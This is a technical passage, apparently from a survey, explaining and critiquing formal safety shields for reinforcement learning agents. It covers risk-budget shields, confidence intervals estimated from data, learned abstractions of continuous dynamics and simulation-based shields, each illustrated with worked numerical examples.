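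β must also be an upper bound. At the closed junction, suppose the shield used the values from two rounds of value iteration, 0.01 for J and 0.5 for E, and the robot started at J with a budget of 0.01. It could go fast and reserve 0.5 for the edge. If it landed there, going slow would use the whole 0.5 for the possible fall and leave nothing for the return to J, which needs at least 0.01, so the robot would have no permitted choice. With a valid upper bound, taking the safest action and announcing β for each next state always stays within the budget.

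The choice can be random because the best safe policy sometimes has to be random. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), which extends the budget to agents without a model, gives an example in which the best policy under a cost limit of 0.5 chooses with equal probability between a rewarding but costly action and one with no cost. A classical shield blocks the costly action. So does a method that only subtracts past costs from a budget, because the costly path exceeds the limit by itself.

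Tracking the budget makes the learning problem larger because the state gains a continuous number and the action gains a number for each possible next state. In tests of the 2025 shield, agents with exact models stayed within their limits throughout training, including in a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states after abstraction. They earned more reward than agents trained with two standard constrained-learning methods. They usually learned a little more slowly than unshielded agents, and much more slowly in a task where the direct route led through lava.

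### Whether the budget contradicts the theorem

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state in their 2026 paper on robust shielding that their shield admits all safe policies and only safe ones. Taken at face value, this is the combination that Heck and colleagues prove impossible. The 2026 paper covers models with uncertain probabilities, but that does not explain the difference, because a known MDP is the special case with only one possible set of probabilities.

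The two results use different definitions of a shield. In Heck and colleagues' definition, the agent submits only a choice of action. In the 2026 paper, the shield stores the current budget in memory, and the agent submits a distribution over pairs of an action and an allocation of budgets. The allocation specifies how much risk the agent intends to take in branches it may never visit, which is the information missing from the impossibility proof.

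The shield can contain every safe policy because a policy that meets the limit can announce, at each step and for every next state, its own probability of harm from there. These probabilities average to the policy's current risk, so they satisfy the first condition. None of them can be lower than the least possible risk, so they also satisfy the second if β is exact. The policy that is fatal on both sides has no valid announcement, since it would need a budget of 1 in each state.

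"Admissible" is therefore a weaker condition than "passes unchanged". It means that the shield permits the same behaviour under some sequence of budget announcements. An agent trained with the budget can learn to make those announcements, but one trained without it proposes only actions, so someone has to write a rule that fills in the budgets.

If that rule uses only the history and the proposed choice, the rule and the shield together form a shield in the sense of Heck and colleagues, and their theorem applies again. For example, a rule that always puts the whole budget on the left rejects the safe policy that takes its risk on the right. The theorem would not cover a rule that could examine the agent's entire policy, because such a rule could calculate the risk in every branch, but shields are meant to work without such analysis. The results do not contradict each other, and the impossibility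 theorem is the one that applies to an existing agent whose policy nobody can analyze.

The claim about containing every safe policy also has conditions. It is exact only if β equals the true least risk. If β is slightly too high, some policies that use the last part of the allowance drop out, and the 2026 paper bounds the lost reward. The bound is 2Bε, where B is the largest possible total reward in absolute value and

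ε = error / (error + limit − β(s₀)),

with "error" standing for the largest gap between β and the true least risk. If the gap is 0.001 and the limit is 0.01 above β(s₀), ε is about 0.09. The closer the limit is to the least achievable risk, the more accurate β has to be.

For this result, though not for safety, a shield computed on an abstraction also requires each history of abstract states and actions to correspond to at most one history of real ones. Otherwise the best safe policy might act differently in real states that the abstraction merges, and the shield could not certify it. In Pac-Man, the coins meet this condition if they all start in place, because Pac-Man's path determines which ones are left.

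All these proofs assume that the transition probabilities are correct. At the original junction, a budget of 0.01 is enough to allow going fast because, in the model, the robot reaches the edge with probability 0.02 and needs a budget of 0.5 there. If the true probability of reaching the edge is 0.04, the shield still allows going fast on a budget of 0.01, but the actual risk is 0.02.

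## Proofs for shields whose probabilities are estimated from data

The safety proof for the budget shield needs the true transition probabilities, which nobody has for a real robot. An engineer usually has counts of how often the robot took each action in each state and how often each next state followed. A proof can start from these counts, but its conclusion then holds only with a stated confidence, and only if the data were generated in the way the proof assumes.

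### From counts to intervals

If the robot takes an action n times in some state and reaches a particular next state k of those times, the point estimate of the transition probability is k/n. Suppose the robot at the junction has gone fast 100 times, with a true chance of 0.02 of landing at the edge each time. There is a 40% chance that it has landed there at most once. In that case, the estimated risk of going fast is at most 0.005, half the true risk, so a shield with a limit of 0.005 lets the robot go fast.

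A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true probability for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the datasets that could have arisen. The number δ is the error allowance. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval:

k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval takes a little more computing. Its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer landings in n attempts would have a chance of only δ/2, and its lower end is the probability at which k or more would. If B⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative function of the beta distribution, the two ends are

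lower = B⁻¹(δ/2; k, n − k + 1) and upper = B⁻¹(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k),

except that the lower end is 0 when k = 0 and the upper end is 1 when k = n.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any bounded random quantity, so it doesn't use the fact that each attempt either leads to the state or doesn't. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared the common methods in *What Are the Odds?* and found that Clopper-Pearson needs fewer samples for the same precision, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, where accident probabilities usually lie. They also warn that, for some probabilities, several popular intervals, including the textbook one based on the normal distribution, miss the true value with probability greater than δ.

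All of a shield's intervals must be right at once. The usual method divides the total allowance equally among the uncertain transitions. This works because the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are related. The junction has four uncertain transitions (two after going fast at J and two after going slow at E), so a total allowance of 0.05 leaves 0.0125 for each. The intervals widen slowly as the number of transitions grows, because δ appears in Hoeffding's formula only inside a logarithm. With four million uncertain transitions instead of four, and the same number of attempts per action, the intervals would be less than twice as wide.

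Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that an action with only one possible next state needs no interval, and an action with two needs only one interval, because the second probability is 1 minus the first.

The error allowance adds to the risk limit. With a limit of 0.01 and an allowance of 0.05, there is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading and the shield guarantees nothing. Someone who collects the data, builds the shield and runs the robot once can therefore be sure only that the overall chance of harm is below about 0.06. A smaller allowance requires little extra data, so there is little reason to leave it larger than the limit.

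### A game against the worst probabilities

Robust value iteration computes risks from intervals. It treats the model as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary then picks the transition probabilities, anywhere within the intervals, to make harm as likely as possible. The update from the previous section gains one extra step:

r(s) = min over actions a of max over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) × r(s′),

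where P(s, a) is the set of distributions that fit the intervals. Unsafe states keep the value 1.

The adversary's best choice is easy to find. Every next state first gets the lower bound on its probability. The remaining probability goes to the most dangerous next state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the second most dangerous, and so on until the total is 1.

Suppose the robot has gone fast at J 1,000 times and landed at the edge 20 times, and has gone slow at E 1,000 times and fallen 500 times. These counts match the true probabilities exactly, but the methods still disagree:

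| Method | Landing at the edge | Falling from the edge | Worst-case risk of going fast at J | Decision at a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Allow |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.011 to 0.034 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.018 | Allow |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.070 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.039 | Block |

The true risk is 0.01, so the Hoeffding shield over-blocks here only because of its choice of formula.

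If the adversary instead minimizes the probability of harm, the same calculation gives the lowest risk that fits the data, about 0.005 with the Clopper-Pearson intervals. The true risk lies between this and the highest risk that fits the data, as long as the intervals contain the true probabilities. In that case, a robust shield, which compares the highest risk with the limit, never permits an action whose true risk exceeds the limit. An optimistic shield, which uses the lowest risk, never blocks an action whose true risk is within the limit.

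The adversary chooses probabilities separately for every state and action, although real uncertainties often have a common cause. Suppose a robot must cross one surface that is dangerous only if its tyres grip badly and then another that is dangerous only if they grip too well. The adversary can assume bad grip on the first surface and excessive grip on the second, even though no tyre makes both crossings dangerous. The calculated risk is therefore still a valid upper bound, but it can be higher than necessary. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that dropping this independence makes the problem NP-hard in general, so for large models the cautious version is usually the only practical one.

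### The robust budget shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) combine these intervals with the risk budget. The average of the announced budgets must still be at most the current budget q, but the shield now calculates that average with the worst distribution in the intervals. Each announced budget must be at least β, which is now an upper bound on the least risk against the adversary.

The safety proof is the same as for known models, except for one added step. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true average of the announced budgets is at most the worst-case average, and so at most q. Every policy that follows the rule therefore meets the risk limit in the real environment, during and after training, with the same confidence as the intervals. This holds for any number of samples, as long as a shield exists.

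At the junction, the Clopper-Pearson intervals raise the risk assigned to going fast from 0.01 to 0.018. A robot with a risk budget of 0.01 can no longer go fast every time, but the rule lets it randomise and go fast with a probability of about 0.54. Its true risk is then 0.0054. The uncertainty leaves almost half of the permitted risk unused, and more data would let the robot use it.

With too little data, there may be no robust shield. If the slow route at J is closed, the lowest possible risk is about 0.0101, but it rises to about 0.019 against the adversary. No robust shield can then meet a limit of 0.015, even though a policy exists whose actual risk is well below it.

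Safety alone would be easy to get from very wide intervals, so the paper also bounds how much reward the shield can cost. If B is the largest possible total reward in absolute value, the best policy under the shield loses at most

2B × [ε + ηH / (κ + ηH)]

compared with the best safe policy in the real environment. The ε is the same as for known models and reflects the gap between β and the exact worst-case risk. The other symbols describe the model error:

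- η is the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any distribution that the intervals allow for the same state and action.
- H is a bound on the expected number of steps until the run has either caused harm or become permanently safe.
- κ is the safety margin, the amount by which some policy beats the risk limit even against the adversary.

The proof modifies the best safe policy. In the learned model, this policy might exceed the limit by up to ηH, because each step can add an error of up to η. Mixing in the policy with the safety margin, with probability ηH / (κ + ηH), cancels the excess exactly. The mixture is therefore safe against the adversary, so the shield can allow it, up to the loss from ε. The mixture loses reward only in the runs that use the policy with the safety margin.

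When the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, a second version of the bound does not depend on H. The repaired policy copies the best policy for T steps and then switches permanently to the safest one. The switch adds a loss term of γᵀ, and the model error accumulates over only T steps. A larger T reduces the loss from switching but increases the accumulated error, so the bound uses the T that minimizes the total.

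These bounds show that the loss disappears as the data grow, but unlike the safety theorem, they are of little use at realistic sample sizes. With a margin of 0.01 and runs of 100 steps, η would have to be about 0.00001 to bring the model-error term down to 0.1. Estimating the probability of a fifty-fifty transition to that precision takes more than ten billion attempts. The paper's general formula for H also grows exponentially with the number of states.

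In the paper's experiments, a heuristic sets the budgets instead of the agent. It adds the same margin to β in every next state, as large as the budget allows. If even a margin of zero exceeds the budget, the program falls back on a precomputed safe choice. In the left/right example, the heuristic gives each side a budget of 0.5, so the agent cannot always take the fatal action on the left and never on the right, although that policy is safe. The near-optimality theorem covers the full shield but not this heuristic.

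### What the proof assumes about the data

The proof requires samples drawn independently from fixed probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect them by running a simulator a set number of times for every state and action. The resulting intervals describe the simulator, so they apply to the real machine only if it has the same probabilities. If the machine's brakes later wear down, the old counts no longer describe it.

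As with any shield learned from samples, the designer must also know the possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

The proofs also assume, less obviously, that all the real states merged into one abstract state have the same safety labels, available actions and probabilities of moving to each abstract state. Suppose instead that the abstract state J covers a dry junction, where going fast leads to the edge with probability 0.001, and an icy one, where the probability is 0.039. If half the samples come from each, the estimate settles at 0.02 and the calculated risk at 0.01. A shield with a limit of 0.015 then allows the robot to go fast, but the risk on ice is 0.0195, and an agent that prefers the icy route takes that higher risk every time. More data make this worse, because the interval shrinks around an average that is wrong for both junctions.

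### Shields from a fixed dataset

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield without a simulator, using only a log of what an earlier controller did. They compute Hoeffding intervals, divide the error allowance over all transitions and run robust value iteration. Their specification requires the agent to reach a target without entering an unsafe state first, so waiting forever also counts as a failure. The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of failure is below a threshold θ, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards.

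They prove that, with the chosen confidence, every action the shield allows has a true failure probability of at most θ. This guarantee is weaker than the budget shield's because it ignores the risks already taken. Even with perfect intervals, such a shield would let the robot cross all three icy patches.

The theorem also assumes that every state has an acceptable action, so it does not apply at the edge E. There, the implementation uses the same kind of fallback as the shield of Brorholt and colleagues.

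A fixed log has the least data on the actions that the old controller avoided. If that controller went fast on only 10 of its 1,000 visits to J, the Hoeffding interval would extend about 0.5 to either side of the estimate. The shield would then block the action at any reasonable limit, and the block would be permanent because no new data can be added to the log.

The proof also has a small statistical gap. Galesloot and colleagues smooth their point estimates by adding a few imaginary observations of every possible next state. With two possible next states, for example, adding four observations of each changes an estimate of 1 in 100 to 5 in 108, or 0.046. They then centre the Hoeffding interval on the smoothed estimate, although Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequency. The proof does not account for the difference between the two, which shrinks as real observations accumulate.

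The shield then constrains safe policy improvement, which looks for a policy that, with high probability, does at least nearly as well as the old controller. One version copies the old controller wherever the log contains too few examples of an action, which is safe only if the old controller was safe. Galesloot and colleagues remove this assumption by shielding the old controller first. They spread the probability it gave to blocked actions evenly over the allowed ones, so a controller that went fast at J half the time would now always go slow. The algorithm then maximises estimated reward using only the allowed actions. This step still uses point estimates, but an error in them can no longer make the algorithm choose a blocked action.

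### Shields that re-estimate while the agent explores

Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the agent's own experience, without a simulator or a log. The agent starts with a map of the possible transitions but no counts of how often each has occurred. By default, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield after every 1,000 episodes.

At first, a robust shield blocks nearly every action as too dangerous. To keep this over-blocking from perpetuating itself, the agent chooses at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps, or about five unshielded choices in a 100-step episode. The shield therefore gives no guarantee for the training run as a whole, however good its intervals are.

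The program can use three kinds of estimate: smoothed point estimates, Hoeffding intervals and "linearly updating intervals". Only the Hoeffding intervals come with a guarantee for finite data, but the program uses linearly updating intervals by default. This method starts with a prior interval for each probability and treats each end as if it summarised earlier observations, ten by default. New counts move both ends towards the observed frequency. If the prior interval is 0 to 1, its width after n attempts is roughly 10/n, but sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. After 100,000 attempts at the junction, the interval for landing at the edge is about 0.0001 wide, while the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.0004. By then the interval usually excludes the true probability, although both ends eventually converge to it.

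Even valid intervals lose their confidence guarantee if a program keeps recomputing them as data arrive. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most of the existing work on estimating MDPs from repeated sampling. An interval with an allowance of 0.1 is wrong at most 10% of the time at one sample size fixed in advance. If the program computes a second interval after collecting more data, the chance that at least one of the two is wrong can be higher. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if the program recomputes the intervals forever with a small enough allowance, there are transition probabilities for which the standard intervals are certain to be wrong at some point. This happens because the observed frequency occasionally differs from the true probability by more than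 any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

The Hoeffding version of the adaptive shield divides its allowed failure probability of 0.1 over the transitions but not over the updates. After ten updates, the allowed probabilities sum to 1, so a union bound gives no assurance that all ten shields were sound.

One remedy is to divide the allowance over time as well. Update number i could receive a share proportional to 1/i², since these shares have a finite sum. Halving the share at each update also gives a finite sum, but if the updates are evenly spaced, the shares shrink so fast that the confidence intervals never narrow to a point, even with unlimited data.

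A better remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler for each candidate value of the probability. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every new observation at odds that would be fair if that candidate were the true value. The gambler betting against the true value has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ units. The interval at any moment contains the candidates whose gamblers have not yet reached 1/δ units. In tests by Kueffner and colleagues, their new methods needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool. An adaptive shield could use the same intervals and update as often as needed, but they would not protect its unshielded exploration.

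### Automata learned from traces

A shield can also be learned from data without estimating probabilities. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use traces to learn the finite automaton that a safety game needs. Traces are records of the agent's actions, the environment's moves and the resulting outputs. The algorithm arranges all traces in a tree whose branches split where the traces differ, then merges nodes that appear to behave alike. Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has not yet tried in one situation if that action led to a crash in a similar one.

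Wrongly merging two nodes can make a harmless action look dangerous. The standard algorithm merges any two nodes unless an observation distinguishes them, which risks wrong merges when there are few observations. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if the same sufficiently long sequence of events has been observed after both.

When the agent has never tried an action, their game sends the unknown transition to a state that counts as safe, so the shield blocks only what the data show to be dangerous. A robust shield based on intervals instead treats missing data as a reason to block. At the junction, without helpful merging, the automaton shield would let the robot go fast until it had fallen from the edge at least twice, once after going slow there and once after going fast, because until then one of the two actions at E would still look safe.

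The safety theorem for hand-made abstractions still holds when the abstraction is learned. If the learned automaton is an abstraction of the real system, every shielded agent satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. The theorem also assumes that the agent's and environment's moves together fully determine the outcome, so a slip on ice, for example, has to appear in the traces as a move by the environment.

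It is harder to establish when the automaton becomes an abstraction. The learning algorithm provably finds the right automaton if the traces contain a certain set of examples, but the shield may keep the agent from ever producing some of them. Waga and colleagues argue that the shield will still end up blocking every unsafe action if the agent eventually explores every allowed action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state, because the traces will then contain all the examples in the set that concern allowed behaviour. They do not bound the number of episodes this takes, or give a confidence level for the shield before then.

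## Proofs for finite abstractions of learned continuous dynamics

Estimating probabilities by counting works only if the agent visits the same states repeatedly. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously almost never does. Its designer can instead divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one abstract state. The real states in a cell behave slightly differently from one another, and a safety proof has to cover all of them.

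### Dividing the state space into cells

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual construction for known dynamics. A regular grid divides the state space into box-shaped cells. A cell C has a transition to a cell C′ under an action if the action can take at least one state in C to C′ in one step. Cells that touch an unsafe region count as unsafe, and the designer then solves the safety game on the cells. If the resulting shield allows an action in a cell, that action is safe in every state of the cell. However, the shield may block an action that is safe in every state of a cell, because the action can still lose the game on the cells.

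In one example, a point circles the origin at a constant distance, with a round obstacle in the centre. A point that starts outside the obstacle never hits it, but on a grid with cells one unit wide, the calculation marks every cell unsafe. The cell with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, for instance, contains points at distances from 1 to about 2.2 from the centre, and the finite model doesn't record the point's distance. A path through the model can therefore enter the cell at its far corner and leave from its near one. A chain of such steps connects every cell to the obstacle, although no real point follows such a path.

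Smaller cells create fewer false transitions, but in a system with six state variables, halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 64. Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead. With the point's angle and distance from the centre as coordinates, each transition stays within one band of distances, and only the cells that touch the obstacle become unsafe.

To find the transitions in the new coordinates, the method maps each cell back to all the original states it represents, applies the dynamics and maps the results forward again. Brorholt and colleagues prove that this gives a safe shield for any choice of coordinates. A bad choice can therefore make the shield block safe actions but not allow unsafe ones. In one test, the shield had to keep a ball bouncing by deciding when to hit it. A grid over height and velocity needed 520,000 cells and took 19 minutes to compute,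 while a grid over mechanical energy and velocity needed 650 cells and took 1.3 seconds. A grid over energy and height marked every cell unsafe, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same energy and height.

Energy is a good coordinate because it stays constant while the ball is in free fall. The researchers knew of no such quantity for a pole balanced on a moving cart, so they ran the game for only three rounds on a coarse grid to get a rough outline of the states where each push becomes unsafe. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the outline and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. The final shield had 400 cells instead of 900.

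The theorem requires the model to include every possible transition. The program finds transitions by sampling states from each cell, so it can miss some. It also checks safety only when the controller acts, so it doesn't count collisions between those times.

### Transition intervals from a learned model

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, build a shield for a continuous system with unknown dynamics. They assume that the next state is

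x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + v(k),

where u(k) is one of finitely many actions, f is the unknown function to learn and v(k) is a random disturbance of limited size.

A Gaussian process estimates f from recorded transitions. Its kernel measures how similar two states are, and the process gives more weight to observations from similar states. It returns a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is larger far from the data. In deep kernel learning, a neural network first transforms both states, and the kernel compares the results. The network can learn which distant states behave alike, so the model can use each observation to predict f at more states.

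The shield also needs a limit on the prediction error. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, prove that at any given state x, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x) × √(B² − γ) + √(λ(x)/2 × ln(2/δ)).

The first term covers the error from having too little data near x, and the second covers the effect of disturbances in the data. A program can calculate γ and λ(x) from the data, the kernel and the largest possible disturbance, but the designer has to supply B, a limit on the complexity of f. In a test with a five-dimensional car model, the average bound was 5.60 with a standard kernel and 0.46 with a deep kernel, while the actual errors averaged 0.51 and 0.06.

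The next step is to predict where the states in a cell can go. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) computes a box that contains the network's output for every state in the cell, then finds the smallest and largest predictions over that box. Adding the possible disturbances gives a set of predicted next states.

Suppose the error bound ε for the cell holds. If the predicted set fits inside a target cell shrunk by ε on every side, the real next state must lie in the target. If the predicted set doesn't overlap the target enlarged by ε on every side, the real next state must lie outside the target. With n state variables, the error bound holds with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, so the transition probability is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ in the first case and at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ in the second. If neither case applies, the interval runs from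 0 to 1.

To get more informative intervals, Reed and Lahijanian split the range of disturbances into parts, apply the test to each part and weight the results by the parts' probabilities. Suppose a robot stands between 8 and 8.5 metres along a platform that ends at 10 metres. The model predicts that going fast moves it forward by 1 metre, with an error of at most 0.1 metres and δ = 0.01. The robot also slips by up to 0.6 metres:

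| Slip | Probability | Predicted position | Fits inside the shrunk platform (up to 9.9 m)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 m backwards | 0.1 | 8.4 to 9.3 m | Yes |
| Up to 0.2 m either way | 0.8 | 8.8 to 9.7 m | Yes |
| 0.2 to 0.6 m forwards | 0.1 | 9.2 to 10.1 m | No |

The robot stays on the platform with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so its risk of falling is at most 0.109, and a shield with a limit of 0.05 blocks the action. With cells half as wide, a robot between 8 and 8.25 metres reaches 9.85 metres at most. The bound on its risk drops to 0.01, so the shield allows the fast action that it had blocked unnecessarily with the larger cell.

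A designer who knows the largest slip but not how likely each slip is can't split the range. The predicted set then runs from 8.4 to 10.1 metres, and the bound on the risk is 1.

### Removing actions until nothing changes

Reed and Lahijanian pair the cells with the states of the specification automaton and compute worst-case risks. The algorithm starts with every action allowed and sets the risk to 1 in states that violate the specification and 0 elsewhere. In each round, it removes the actions whose worst-case risk has reached the limit. If no action would remain in a state, it keeps the safest one. It then sets each state's risk to that of its most dangerous remaining action. Whenever the algorithm removes an action, it resets the risks and starts again with the smaller set of actions. It stops when both the set and the risks stop changing.

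The calculation uses the most dangerous remaining action, so it covers every sequence of choices the shield permits, unlike the threshold shields of Jansen and colleagues. On the path with three icy patches, the algorithm forbids the first crossing and allows the second, as the pessimistic shield of Heck and colleagues does.

Reed and Lahijanian's claim that the result is the maximal set of safe policies is too strong. Crossing the first patch and avoiding the second is equally safe, but the shield forbids it. The algorithm can also remove an action because a dangerous action could follow it, even though it removes that dangerous action in the same round. It never restores the first action. Both faults make the shield block more than it needs to, but the safety argument still holds.

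### Carrying safety over to the real system

The correctness theorem states that if a cell's worst-case risk in the interval MDP is below the limit, the real system violates the specification with a probability below that limit from every starting state in the cell. Reed and Lahijanian state it for policies that take the same action throughout a cell, but a neural network may take different actions within one. The underlying induction is more general, as Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) show in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. Suppose the calculated risks are valid upper bounds for k − 1 steps. For k steps, the true probability of moving from a real state to each cell lies within its interval, and the risk over the remaining steps is at most the bound for the cell that the system reaches. The adversary's worst choice therefore gives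 a risk at least as high as the true risk, whichever allowed action the agent takes.

The theorem depends on the intervals containing the true probabilities, which is harder to prove than the induction. Reed and Lahijanian require a bounded disturbance because an unbounded one, such as Gaussian noise, eventually drives the system out of any bounded region. However, a positive δ has the same effect in their model because it gives the adversary a small chance of ending the run at every step. The worst-case risk over an infinite horizon is therefore 1. With one state variable and δ = 0.000001, that risk reaches about 63% after a million steps. A program that stops iterating when the computed risks barely change can miss such slow growth.

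The formulas also treat δ as a fresh chance of error at each step, but once the data are fixed, the model's error in a given state is the same on every visit. If that error exceeds the bound, the shield may make the same mistake every time, so a rigorous guarantee has to state the confidence in the data separately from the risk limit.

Another gap is that the error bound holds with probability 1 − δ at each state taken alone, but the construction needs it to hold at every state in a cell at once, which can be less likely.

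The probabilistic bound also assumes independent samples and a kernel chosen without looking at them. In one experiment, Reed and Lahijanian trained the network on all 1,000 observations for each action and then reused 100 of them for the predictions. They also propose reusing data from the agent's training, but those samples are not independent because each state depends on earlier disturbances.

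A second bound by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian avoids all of these problems by replacing the term containing δ with the largest effect that any bounded disturbances could have had on the prediction. It therefore holds with certainty, at all states at once, and does not need independent samples. However, this bound is larger, which causes more over-blocking. For the car model with a deep kernel, it rises from 0.46 to 1.48. Both bounds still need a correct value of B.

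### The bound on the complexity of the dynamics

A kernel κ defines a family of functions, built from weighted sums such as f(x) = Σ αᵢ κ(x, xᵢ). The complexity of such a sum is its norm,

‖f‖ = √(Σ αᵢ αⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs i and j.

The proof assumes that the true dynamics belong to this family, or are limits of such sums, and that their norm is at most B. A function can have small values everywhere and still have a large norm if large weights nearly cancel.

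Jackson and colleagues propose an upper bound B on the norm of f, and the later work on error bounds also recommends it. The bound is the largest absolute value of f divided by the square root of the smallest value of the kernel. This formula can give a value smaller than the norm. For example, if the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2) on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and f is the difference between two copies of it centred at −0.05 and 0.05, the formula gives about 0.057, but the norm is about 0.100. An error bound that uses this value of B may be too small, and the shield may then allow unsafe actions.

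Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite sample gives only a lower bound on the norm, because the function may vary more between the sampled points. They estimate an upper bound from how quickly the approximation improves as the samples get denser. Their method needs noise-free samples and excludes the Gaussian kernel, which Reed and Lahijanian give as their example.

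Researchers in safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings of a machine while avoiding dangerous ones, have met the same problem. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that all the implementations they knew of used rules of thumb that invalidate the safety guarantees. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) notes significant safety violations in experiments where the norm bound was too small.

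A learned kernel makes B still harder to justify. Suppose the network gives the same output for a dry floor and an icy one. Every function in the kernel's family then has the same value on both floors, so if the robot behaves differently on ice, no value of B is large enough. The model's estimated uncertainty on ice would also be low because it has plenty of data from the dry floor. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian warned in their 2023 paper that a badly trained network can make the kernel underestimate uncertainty. In their 2024 paper, they say only that it is "reasonable to expect" that a norm bound for the standard kernel carries over to the deep one.

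### Related guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods replace the norm with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state changes slightly. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, build interval MDPs from noisy observations and a Lipschitz bound. Their guarantee has a separately stated confidence, but it covers policies computed for a task, not a shield around an arbitrary agent. A Lipschitz bound is easier for an engineer to relate to a machine's physics, but finite data can't prove it either, since f could change sharply between two observations. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still assumes a known Lipschitz bound for unknown nonlinear systems.

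*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) constructs a runtime shield. It uses one set of runs to propose a larger safe region and a separate set to certify the region before the shield uses it. The model is a linear MDP, in which the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, so the designer needs suitable features instead of a norm bound.

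The robust budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can permit more than the action-removal algorithm because it lets the agent divide its risk between branches. But it requires merged states to have equal transition probabilities, which is rarely true of a grid over continuous dynamics. Reed and Lahijanian's intervals allow these probabilities to differ within a cell.

All of these methods require knowing the current state, or at least its cell. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) models uncertain perception and guarantees safety over H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. Here β is the minimum probability that an allowed action would also pass a shield with perfect perception, and γ is the minimum probability that the system stays safe after such an action. If βγ is 0.99, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps is about 37%.

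Dynamics models that consist only of a neural network lack a formal error bound. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian described finding one as an open problem in 2023, which is why they combined the network with a Gaussian process. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes training neural world models together with finite abstractions whose error can be measured, but presents this as a research programme, not a finished method. Without a formal bound, a designer can draw a grid over a neural model's predictions but doesn't know how far to shrink or enlarge the cells.

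## Shields that sample futures in a neural world model

A shield can also check actions by simulation, without cells or a table of risks. When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates forward from the current state and checks whether an accident follows. It examines only futures that start from that state, so it can handle environments with far too many states to list. But it has to repeat the simulation at every step, and its decisions depend on how accurate the simulation is.

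### Searching ahead in the real simulator

*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield for neural network agents that play Atari 2600 console games in an emulator. The shield plays ahead in the same emulator and then rolls the game back. Its simulation is perfect because the emulator is also the agents' actual environment.

The shield allows an action if at least one sequence of further actions avoids every unsafe state for the next H steps. One sequence is enough because the games are deterministic once they have started. If several actions qualify, the shield picks the one the agent ranks highest. If none qualifies, the shield lets the agent's choice through.

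With 18 actions and H = 5, there are up to 18⁵ sequences, or about 1.9 million. The search is usually much shorter, because the shield first follows the agent's choices and looks for alternatives only if those choices lead to a violation.

Searching five steps ahead is enough to enforce some rules. In the shooting game Assault, the player's gun overheats after too many shots, and the player can prevent this by holding fire even at the last moment. But in Bowling, the ball can miss all the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw. Searching that far ahead is impossible because each extra step can multiply the work by 18. The method also needs an emulator of the environment at runtime, which a robot in a street doesn't have.

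### How a world model generates a future

A world model replaces the emulator with neural networks fitted to the agent's experience. The shields below use the world model of Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed. A Dreamer agent improves its policy entirely in futures that its own model generates, which researchers call imagined futures. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, list the components, of which these matter most to a shield:

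| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
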